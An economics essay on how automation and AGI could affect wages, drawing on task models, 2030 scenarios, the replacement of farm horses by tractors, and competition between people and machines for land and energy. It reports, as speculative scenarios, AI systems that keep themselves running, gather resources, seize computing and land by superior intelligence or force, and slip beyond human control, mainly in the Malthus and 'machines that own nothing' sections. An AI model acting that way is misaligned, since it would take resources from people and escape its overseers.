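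At first, automation raises wages. Machines do large amounts of the work that can be automated, and workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, where each of them adds more. But as machines become able to do more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into fewer of them. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. By the time machines can do ten tasks in eleven, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks to keep wages higher, and a worker earns what an equivalent machine earns.

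The timing depends on how much complicated work there is. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages keep rising roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year. If they finish in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If they finish in five, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large part of the work but leave a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover from around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

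Caselli and Manning's result does not rule out the collapse in this model, even though the basic version has no land and doubling all inputs doubles output, because the return on capital rises. By the paper's parameters, capital earns about 6% a year after wear and tear at the start, and 40% once people and machines are interchangeable. Trammell and Korinek describe the mechanism in a model with two kinds of firm, one that uses only robots and one that uses workers and their equipment. When robots improve, investors put their money into robots and stop equipping workers, which lowers what a worker can produce. Ricardo's farmer is a similar case, except that he diverted food rather than equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of output in the firms with workers, wages rise only when those workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'.

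How far wages fall is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level. That would be a disaster for an average worker in a rich country, though they would probably not starve. This figure assumes that a unit of labour and a unit of capital are equally good at an automated task. Trammell and Korinek show that other assumptions fit today's economy equally well and give a different final wage. They consider the initial rise robust, but think the later fall depends on how the transition goes.

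Korinek and Suh's own extensions also include both worse and better outcomes for wages. If a fixed factor accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even when some tasks always remain for people. If machines automate research as well, technology can improve so fast that wages take off again after a collapse. A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start doing so in about the fourteenth year, and wages would keep growing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced.

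### Pay tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result for wages. In his model, AGI can do any job, but every job takes some computing power, which is always limited. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

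As computing power grows, machines start doing every kind of bottleneck work. If some of it were left entirely to people, as comparative advantage might suggest, that part would stop growing and limit growth in the rest, because the number of people is fixed. People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, or do supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate.

A worker's pay then depends on the computing power that the worker saves. Suppose it takes four servers to do a nurse's job, and each server could otherwise produce £10,000 a year. The nurse earns £40,000 whether the country has a thousand or a million times as many servers. Her pay stays the same while her share of the economy shrinks towards zero. People in supplementary work that machines never take over earn less than the cost of replacing them, because if they earned more, somebody would automate the job.

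Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't end up with lower total wages than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving some of them into the zone would raise total output, and competition would already have moved them. This argument counters the comparative advantage example above, because the letter-writer who earns £2 a day could give up letters and work for other people in the same position, as everybody did before the machines came.

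But people in such a zone would need somewhere to live, fields, and tools. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if other scarce inputs matter, since the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects AGI to ease this by expanding the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land, and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that people own the land. That is true of people as a whole, but it doesn't help tenants, who don't own the land they live on.

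Individual workers can lose out even where the proof holds. If engineers find a way to do the nurse's job with two servers, her pay roughly halves. How suddenly this happens depends on what limits automation. Workers move gradually from one task to the next if computers are scarce, but if computers are plentiful and only the software is missing, pay in an occupation drops as soon as machines can do its last task.

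### How good a substitute, and how scarce the land

Barnett's long-run result requires a factor of production in fixed supply and machines that are perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek examined both conditions together. If machines are perfect substitutes and land is scarce, wages stagnate in the long run even when technology improves people's work and machines' work equally. If technology improves only machines' work, wages fall.

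Wages could keep rising if people's work differs even slightly from machines', because a richer economy then bids up the price of what only people provide. Land and other natural resources account for less than 5% of output today. If their share stayed at 5%, the condition that Trammell and Korinek derive implies that wages would keep rising unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people were above 20, which would make them almost interchangeable. Allen's estimate for capital and labour in the Industrial Revolution was about 0.2. But if machines and natural resources can't substitute for each other, the share going to natural resources would rise towards 100% and growth would stop.

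Customers might make up the difference if they prefer to have people do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which people may want to keep human even when machines could do them. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. But these jobs could also disappear, because people may come to think it wrong to leave sentencing to biased human judges if machines are fairer, and a robot priest could pass for human by making small mistakes on purpose.

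### Scenarios to 2030

These models describe where an economy might end up, and their dates are assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the next few years in more detail. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September. It covers the United States up to 2030 and separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from all others. It presents three scenarios without giving their probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The table compares GDP and wages with those in an economy without AI.

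| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

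In these scenarios, no occupation's pay falls close to a machine's running cost. Even in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn only slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026, because the wage growth expected without AI, about 2% a year, offsets most of AI's effect on their pay. The greater danger is having no wage at all, which happens to nearly one in five cognitive workers. The balance between job losses and lower pay depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If it adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%, but their wage would be 42% lower than without AI.

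Electricians and care workers do well in these figures because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Office workers who lose their jobs can look for physical work, and the people already doing that work become scarce relative to what AI produces. If robots could do it too, the reason for the 34% gain would disappear. Korinek and colleagues give this as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

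The supply of capital matters as much here as in Simon's equation. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would be 30% higher than without AI if savers could provide unlimited capital at today's return. If capital were slow to expand, the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI, and also lower than today's. In the substantial scenario, slow capital growth would leave it 1.6% lower than without AI but still higher than today's. In the extreme scenario, then, pay can drop well before AGI and without any shortage of land, but by far less than Barnett has in mind.

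### Wages and welfare

All of these results concern pay, and a person whose wage doesn't cover the cost of living may still live well. Barnett is broadly optimistic about people's welfare because they could live on investments, government support or charity. But he thinks people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and then low wages would matter a great deal. Some online critics complained that he spent a whole article on wages too low to buy food and didn't distinguish wages from welfare until near the end.

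Most of these scenarios would leave plenty to share. In the worked example where capital keeps pace, workers earn 63% of their old wage, while land rent alone is six times the country's entire output before AGI. In the extreme scenario for 2030, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would fully make up cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

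Compensating workers gets harder if AI replaces many of them without being much more productive than they were. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which GDP rises by 7.2%, capital is slow to expand, and compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the gain. They also note that transfers on this scale in response to new technology are unprecedented. When Chinese imports hit particular American regions, most of the compensation that economists thought possible was never paid.

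## What happened to working horses

In Ricardo's example, a farmer dismisses fifty men and gives their food to horses. A century later, American farmers replaced their horses with tractors. Horses are the best-measured case of a working population losing the resources that supported it to machines, because US officials counted the animals, the tractors and the acres that grew feed.

### Why railways made more work for horses

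The first machines to compete with horses ended up raising the demand for horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the new railway had reduced that to one. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

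Locomotives could replace coach horses on long routes, but horses still had to haul goods from the station to the shop. Because trains made freight cheap, there were far more goods to haul, and this extra short-distance work outweighed the lost coach work. Trains and carthorses were what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one made the other more valuable. Much farm machinery also increased the demand for horses, since reapers and binders needed teams to pull them. Workers gain in the same way early in Korinek and Suh's model, while machines can do only some of the tasks.

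### What it took to feed them

A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Between 1880 and 1920, roughly 22% of the cropland Americans harvested fed farm draft animals, and another 5% fed draft animals in cities and mines. The land growing their feed peaked in 1915 at about 93 million acres, 79 million for farm animals and 14 million for the rest. Farm horses and mules also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture.

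Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, calculated that at 1954 crop yields, a 100-acre farm needed about seven work animals, which ate the produce of 22 acres. Crops failed on another four acres, leaving the produce of 74 acres for everyone else.

### Four decades of horses and tractors

American farms had about 1,000 petrol tractors in 1910, a million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960. In Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the change looks very different depending on what one counts.

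| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms that had tractors still kept horses or mules. Early tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, so their owners needed horses for the rest of the work. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing crops and power the equipment it towed, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors take over hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

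Falling prices also kept horses working. As tractors spread, farmers would pay less for a horse, and by 1925 an adult horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after inflation. Hay got cheaper too, partly because fewer animals were eating it. Horses that northern farms and cities no longer wanted pushed down prices in the South, giving farmers there less reason to buy a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they had taken as trade-ins south.

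Cheaper feed didn't save working horses, because feed was only part of their upkeep. Horses also needed care every day, whether they worked or not, and American farmers still spent 792 million hours on this in 1944. Those hours became more expensive as farm wages rose relative to the price of tractors and fuel.

### Breeders gave up first

Horse breeders anticipated the fall in demand long before most farmers had a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one, a ratio similar to the Tobin's q that economists use to study investment in general. When the ratio fell by 10% and stayed there, the number of colts per horse fell by roughly 7% to 9%. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed studs as a decade earlier. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only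 half the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the population.

Meanwhile, the average age of the existing animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935. By the mid-1920s, horses usually accounted for only 15% to 30% of the power farmers were adding. Yet four farms in five still had horses or mules in 1930, so the number still at work was a poor guide to the horse's prospects.

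The number of horses and mules on farms fell roughly 89%, from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Other accounts give 85% or 88%, depending on which animals they count and from what year. The population shrank mostly because breeders didn't replace the animals that died, much as Ricardo expected the number of labourers to shrink when wages fell below subsistence. Slaughter accounted for less of the decline. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and even at its later peak that share was under half.

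### Where the land went

By 1960, feed for horses and mules took only 5 million acres of cropland. Farmers used the cropland no longer needed for feed to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the horses' pasture to dairy cows and beef cattle. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that, without any new land clearing, the tractor added about 30% to the cropland available for other uses.

To estimate what Americans gained from farm mechanisation, Steckel and White imagined the country in 1954 without tractors or the machines that depended on them. It would have needed 14.4 million farm workers instead of 6 million. Feeding the extra horses while growing the same crops would have taken 432 million acres, when at most 400 million were usable, so the country would have had to give up its grain exports. They put the benefit of mechanisation at 8% of that year's national output, nearly all of it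 from freeing workers for other jobs. They doubt that the United States could have fed its 1954 population without both the machines and the higher crop yields of the period.

These gains hurt many farmers. The additional land almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices, which contributed to the farm crises between the wars. By 1960 the tractor had removed the need for at least 1.7 million farm workers, which accounted for over a quarter of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Factories and services eventually employed the people who left, but there was no comparable new work for the horses.

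### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that rising productivity, usually measured as output per worker, doesn't show that employers will keep needing workers. If farmers bring in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, output per horse keeps rising even as horses become a worse buy than tractors. Output per telephone operator likewise rises as automatic switchboards replace operators, and it becomes infinite when the last one is dismissed.

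He made the comparison more bluntly in 1983, in a passage reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015). He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that people's role as the most important factor of production would therefore diminish, as the horse's did before tractors eliminated it. He also didn't think lower pay would help for long. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his remark that a farmer couldn't have put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. The farm record suggests that cheaper horses did delay the switch to tractors, especially in the South, but only for a while.

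Leontief didn't expect people to accept the fate of horses. Horses don't vote, he observed, so getting rid of them caused no political problem. *Jobs threatened by machines* (Porter, 2016) quotes him as saying that if horses had been able to join a party, they might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". He wanted governments to shorten the working week and supplement wages with other income. Without such policies, he wrote, people who suddenly had all their goods and services provided without work would starve in Paradise, because nobody would earn a wage.

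Leontief's model for a better outcome was a prosperous Iowa farm family in 1982. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of its income was in effect wages. It now worked far less, and its labour might have earned no more than before, but it lived much better on the return from its machinery. The transition was painless because the same family received the income from both labour and machinery. Conversable Economist objects that Leontief left out the neighbours. Farming employed 25% to 30% of American workers at the start of that half-century and 2% or 3% at the end, so most of the families who had once farmed nearby didn't own the new machines.

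### How the forecast fared

Leontief feared that unemployment would keep rising from one business cycle to the next. It was above 10% in the United States when he wrote in 1982, but it soon fell, and in several later periods it was 5.5% or lower. Conversable Economist suggests that new technology made wages more unequal instead. Leontief's detailed work was less gloomy than his comparison of workers to horses. In 1986, Leontief and Duchin studied manufacturing, offices, schools and health care, and concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, after allowing for the workers needed to make the computers.

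According to Porter, most economists still rejected the comparison in 2016, though he thought that consensus was weakening. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggested that AI would take over many of the tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. *우리는 말(馬)이 아니다* ("We are not horses"), a column in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is glad to have been wrong about AI wiping out entry-level office jobs. It also describes the payments company Klarna, which replaced outsourced customer service staff with a chatbot in 2024. Klarna found that the chatbot couldn't handle complicated enquiries and brought people back as freelancers, on less secure terms.

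Leontief was wrong about the timing, and the evidence of the past forty years has favored his critics. But that evidence doesn't show what would happen if machines could do everything. By 1900, the number of American horses had been growing for sixty years, even as the telegraph and the railway arrived. An observer then could have expected the growth to continue, and would have been right until a machine could do nearly all of a horse's work.

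### Where people differ from horses

Some of the differences are economic. The Korean column argues that horses had a single job, pulling carriages, whereas people have thousands and can retrain. But horses also ploughed, hauled, worked in mines and pulled omnibuses, and they lost these jobs separately as engines improved. The column is right that retraining is an advantage, since a farmhand could learn to drive the tractor that replaced the horses. The advantage lasts only as long as there is work that people can learn and machines can't do as cheaply, so it would offer little protection against AGI.

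Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the strongest reason to expect human work to last is that some customers want to deal with a person, such as a teacher, counsellor, actor or the staff of a favourite bar. Horses had some protection of this kind too. The United States had 5.3 million of them in 1999, about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918. Almost all were kept for recreation, because a machine can't replace the animal in a riding lesson. Demand for human company could be much greater, but somebody still has to be able to pay for it.

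Another difference is that owners bred horses for their work and stopped when it no longer paid. People can't legally be owned, and parents don't have children as an investment in farm labour. A fall in the value of labour would therefore not shrink the human population as quickly, and the people already alive would still need food and homes. They also have no owner with a financial reason to feed them.

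The remaining protections depend on law and politics. Horses owned nothing, so once their work was worth less than their keep, they could rely only on their owners' affection. People can own the machines that replace them, as Leontief's Iowa family did. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, but cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of that wealth. For most of that half, property would not replace a lost wage unless governments redistributed it or taxed its owners.

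People can also vote for such changes, or revolt if their government ignores them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that Leontief missed important differences like these between people and horses, though he had made the point about voting himself in 1979. Votes have more influence in some countries than in others, and although people can use them to claim resources, they may still not get them.

The freed land also complicates the comparison. Tractors ran on oil and needed almost no cropland, so land that had grown feed for horses was used to grow food for people. Machines that replace people would leave as much for human use only if they also used resources that people don't need.

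## How people and machines compete for land and energy

Tractors ran on oil, so they did not compete with people for farmland. But data centres and robots need electricity and space, which people also need. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, studied how this overlap could affect wages in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They start with a machine that does exactly the same work as a person. If somebody adds one such machine and nothing else changes, output rises by what the machine produces, and its owner receives that amount. But labour is now a little less scarce, so every worker's pay falls slightly, and the owners of factories and tools gain exactly what the workers lose.

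Over a longer period, investors build more factories and tools for the machines to work with. If they can expand everything without limit, the economy keeps growing even without better technology, and wages can return to their original level. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but they can buy as much as before.

The result changes if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Its scarcity eventually limits growth, its owners collect the gains, and real wages fall. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run for the same reason.

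Workers can lose out even if no business runs short of land. Suppose machines can make more of everything except homes near the city centre. A wage still buys as many clothes and phones as before, but rich owners outbid workers for the central homes. The workers move to the outskirts and spend more of the day commuting.

Scarce land would also change what inventors work on. As land takes a larger share of income, inventions that save land become more profitable than those that save labour. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, all technological progress eventually goes into getting more out of each acre. The economy could then keep growing, but only as fast as land became more productive.

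### The return of Malthus

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow until they run short of resources. In a more speculative part of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz apply his argument to people and AI systems together. They assume that people can't or don't own the most advanced systems, which earn and spend money for themselves. Such a system would have reason to keep itself running, improve itself and gather resources, because all three help with almost any goal.

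The human and machine populations both need resources to grow. Raising a person takes food, housing and many years, and human biology hardly changes. Building a machine takes energy, silicon and aluminium, and the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that pace, the money that builds one machine today would build 32 equally powerful ones ten years from now.

At first most people would notice only the benefits. The machines would mainly consume materials that people have little use for, such as silicon, and they would make many goods cheaper. Programmers and owners of useful patents would do very well, while incomes would fall for people without skills that suited the new economy. Later, as the machines multiplied, they would need more land and energy. Prices would rise beyond what ordinary incomes could cover, and people would have to cut back.

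Malthus expected hunger to reduce the population. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people now choose how many children to have, so the population could fall without anyone starving. This could happen if more and more couples decided that, at the prices they faced, they couldn't give two children the space, education and prospects they wanted. American horse breeders likewise cut back long before most horses had lost their work. A shrinking population would be poor evidence that competition from machines had begun to have this effect, though, since birth rates in most rich countries are already too low to replace the population, and machines did not cause that by buying up land.

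People own the land at the start, but Korinek and Stiglitz think many would sell it. An AI system might earn more from a field than any farmer could, and so offer more for it, and people may give future income less weight than machines do. A family that sold its field at a high price would be richer that year, but if it spent the money, its children would have neither the field nor the proceeds. For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz consider limiting such sales.

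### An island with two populations

Korinek had put this contest into a single equation for his January 2018 talk:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the fixed factor, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. A person needs s_h units of output a year to live, and a machine needs s_m to keep running. The economy makes only one good, which both people and machines use for upkeep.

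For example, suppose that on an island T is 1 and α is one half. A person and a machine each need one ration a year, but the machine does four times as much work (A_h = s_h = s_m = 1 and A_m = 4). People, machines and rations are all counted in millions.

Without machines, the island supports a million people, who produce a million rations. Their wages come to half of that, because the land is so crowded that one more worker adds only half a ration. They receive the other half as rent on the land, which they own.

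In Korinek's model, machines are worth having once (1 − α) × A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h. On this island, that means a machine must do more than twice as much work as a person with the same upkeep. These machines do four times as much, so it is worth adding them until one more would produce only enough to cover its own upkeep, by which point output has doubled. A person does a quarter of a machine's work and so earns a quarter of their own upkeep.

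| Who receives the land rent | People | Machines | Output | Wage, as a share of a person's upkeep | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| People | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 25% | 1 |
| People receive five ninths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 13% | 2 |

When people receive all the rent, the island can support a third more of them than before, though their wages cover only a quarter of their upkeep. When the rent goes to machines, more machines get built, the wage falls to an eighth of a ration, and nobody can live on it. Output is highest in the row where no people are left, so ranking the outcomes by growth alone would put that one first.

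Owning the machines does not help much here, because in the second row each machine earns exactly its upkeep and leaves its owner nothing. Korinek notes that it makes no difference whether people own the machines or the machines are unowned and have no wealth. The income that keeps people alive comes from the land. Real investors would expect some return on a machine, which the model leaves out, but competition among them would push that return down. Competition can't push down income from land in the same way, because no one can make more land.

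The outcome also depends on how the owners spend the rent. If a human landlord bought only his own food and spent the rest on more machines, the island would end up almost the same as if machines owned the land.

People's share of the rent can become very small without making them poorer. If each machine did a hundred times as much work as a person, instead of four times, about 2% of the rent would be enough to support the original million people. But they would need that 2%, because their wages would cover only half a percent of their upkeep.

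Korinek assumes, as Malthus did, that the population grows until income per person is just enough to live on. If the population instead stayed at a million and the islanders received all the rent, each would have 1.25 rations a year instead of one. Wages and rent together would rise, as Restrepo expects when land is scarce. But the income of an islander with no land would fall from half a ration to a quarter.

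### Machines that own nothing

Korinek showed that if machines keep becoming more productive, both the value of people's work and the number of people fall towards zero. People survive in three cases: if machines have no property rights, so that all the rent goes to people; if machines don't need the fixed factors used to produce people's food and other goods; or if machines need something that only human workers can provide.

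The law currently protects people by not letting machines own land. Companies can own land, however, and Korinek suggests that large technology companies may be early examples of artificial agents. They build up wealth and spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, while their shareholders have little control. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* gives the example of server farms, on which technology companies spent $20 billion in 2018. Google alone expects capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion this year, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

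The comparison is overstated for today's companies. People own shares in them, directly or through pension funds, and can sell those shares to buy food, even if the companies reinvest all their profit.

AI systems might also gain resources without any change in property law. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists superior intelligence and brute force as possible means, and gives computer viruses as an example. A virus uses other people's processing power and electricity, and it doesn't need to be conscious to do so. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could keep control of machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves, since the cleverest people have not always decided who owns what. They doubt people could control machines that were far more intelligent, and compare the attempt to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

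Even if people keep everything, this exception protects them only as a group. Highland landlords, for example, earned higher rents from sheep, but the tenants they removed did not benefit. People without property would still depend on taxes and transfers, or on land that governments set aside for them.

### Machines that need different resources

If machines ran on something people had no use for, as tractors nearly did, they could multiply without making food or housing more expensive. Korinek is unsure what would limit growth once AI can do people's work, and names energy and rare earths as candidates. A shortage of energy would hurt people much more than a shortage of rare earths, because growing food takes a great deal of energy.

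*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, relies on a weaker version of this exception. It accepts that machines need energy but argues that a shortage of chips may limit their number, and that comparative advantage can then keep people in well-paid jobs. In the essay's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor $200, but the same chips could produce $2,000 doing engineering, so the chips go to engineering and the human doctor keeps her job.

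That protection disappears if owners can always turn more energy into more chips, because taking energy away from people may then be profitable. Noahpinion therefore describes the loss of land and energy as a greater danger than the loss of jobs. But the essay argues that energy is probably not the real limit today. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive.

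*Conversation with Noah Smith* objects that this describes only a moment. An investor who looks further ahead would ask whether the resources that support a worker could instead help build another chip factory. The objection seems right over any long period. Chips are scarce, but computing capacity is still growing fast in the estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite. The shortage gives people time, and possibly good wages while it lasts.

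Markets have moved necessities away from poor people before. Noahpinion mentions the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and India in the late nineteenth century, where growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, distant buyers could outbid local people.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case of this. In one of its scenarios, farmland earns more when it is used for solar panels and other equipment for machines than for crops, region after region gives up farming, and most people starve within a few years. Markets would produce this outcome only if people had already lost their incomes. When food becomes scarce, its price rises, and farming some of the land becomes profitable again as long as people have money to spend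 on food. On the island, landowners can always outbid machines for what they need to eat because their rent rises with the price of land, but people who live on wages can't. People in the scenario also lose their political power, whereas Noahpinion expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before anyone starves.

Households and data centers already both buy large amounts of electricity, and this competition has a measurable effect on household bills. Land is less of a problem so far because a data center takes up little space relative to the revenue it generates, but the solar farms needed to power many more data centers would take up far more land.

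### Machines that need workers

At present, machines depend completely on people. Engineers design the chips, electricians wire the buildings, and miners dig up the copper. Whoever wants more machines has to pay these people enough to live on, so Korinek's exception for essential human labour applies today.

Korinek's exception requires people to supply something that machines need, and it would no longer hold with AGI. In Restrepo's model, the only jobs eventually left entirely to people are ones that growth doesn't depend on, and those jobs don't meet the requirement.

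People's contribution could also become very small long before machines stop using it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. By this measure, people still do nearly all the thinking. The same estimates put the eventual limit for computers at 10^54 operations a second. If computers reached that limit, eight billion brains would account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

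This exception is therefore the strongest of the three today and the least likely to last. If people rely on it and do not secure ownership or reserved resources while it holds, they will have little to bargain with afterwards.

### When automation lowers the rent

Korinek and Stiglitz expect the owners of fixed factors to take the gains from automation. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this need not happen. Song's economy has a good that automation makes cheaper, a fixed good such as well-placed land, and a general resource that people can either consume directly or use to produce the automated good. If people all value land and direct consumption in the same proportion, then:

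rent = k × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the general resource, q is the price of one unit of the automated good, X is the quantity people buy, and k is their spending on land per unit of the general resource they consume. Because M is fixed, rent rises only if qX, the total spending on the automated good, falls. A lower price doesn't guarantee this, because people may buy so much more of the good that they spend as much as before.

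Suppose M is 100, k is one half, and automation halves the cost of the automated good.

| | Spent on the automated good | Consumed directly | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| After, if people buy the same quantity | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| After, if they buy twice as much | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| After, if they buy three times as much | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Whether rents rise or fall depends on how quickly people get enough of a good that becomes cheaper. If washing became cheaper, few households would do three times as much laundry. Most would have more left to spend on a better location, and rents would rise. But if people had an almost unlimited appetite for cheap AI services, they would spend more on those services and less on location, and rents would fall.

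In Song's model, the share of land each person gets to use is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power, after paying for automated goods, and their share of land ownership. With k at one half, the weights are two thirds and one third. A tenant with average purchasing power therefore gets two thirds of an average share of land, whether the rent is 20 or 40. A higher rent alone doesn't reduce a tenant's share in this model, but a loss of purchasing power would. Song takes people's resources as given and doesn't analyze wages, so the model can't show whether automation would cause that loss.

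A fixed supply also doesn't guarantee its owner a high income. If demand for the automated good stops growing and better software gets more from each chip, even a fixed stock of chips loses nearly all its rent. Chips stay valuable only while their supply limits how much the economy can produce.

Song's result fits energy poorly because, in the main model, people consume the fixed good but producers don't use it to make the automated good. That is true of a flat with a view, but both households and data centres use electricity. If cheaper AI led people to use three times as much of it, the price of the fixed good would fall under Song's equation, even though the extra servers would push up the price of power. Song's condition applies best to things like housing in sought-after places, and Korinek's island is the better guide for resources that machines use directly.

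### More energy, on Earth and in orbit

AI might help remove the scarcity. Korinek and Stiglitz say that each limit could be overcome in turn, as the expected shortage of fossil fuels seems to have been. They also say that people use only about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the Sun, though the share is probably nearer 0.01%, based on the numbers in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Either figure leaves a lot of room for energy use to grow.

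However, more land and energy would raise wages only while the supply grew faster than owners could build machines to use it. After that, the gain would go to whoever owned the new land. If the island doubled in size, it would eventually have twice the output, twice the rent and room for twice as many people. The wage would still be a quarter of a ration, because owners would add machines until one more again earned only its upkeep.

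Nachtrieb and Smith doubt that supply could keep up for long. They calculate how many years of steady growth would bring energy use to various physical limits.

| Growth in energy use per year | All sunlight reaching Earth | Waste heat brings Earth to 100°C | The Sun's entire output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 years | 1,000 years | 3,060 years |
| 3% | 303 years | 333 years | 1,020 years |
| 15% | 61 years | 67 years | 204 years |

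Nachtrieb and Smith take the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, 15%, and apply it to all the energy the world uses. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that smaller amount would add about 40 years to the bottom row. A more serious doubt is whether any such growth would continue for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith expect higher energy prices and more efficient computers to slow it, but higher prices would also hurt households. They call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

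Several companies are trying to put data centers in space, where they would take up no farmland and use no household's electricity. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips, WXXI News reports. SpaceX expects to start launching AI satellites as early as 2028, and KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) describes its plan with the chipmaker Nvidia for a fleet of a million. Google says solar panels in low orbit can collect nearly eight times as much power as panels on the ground.

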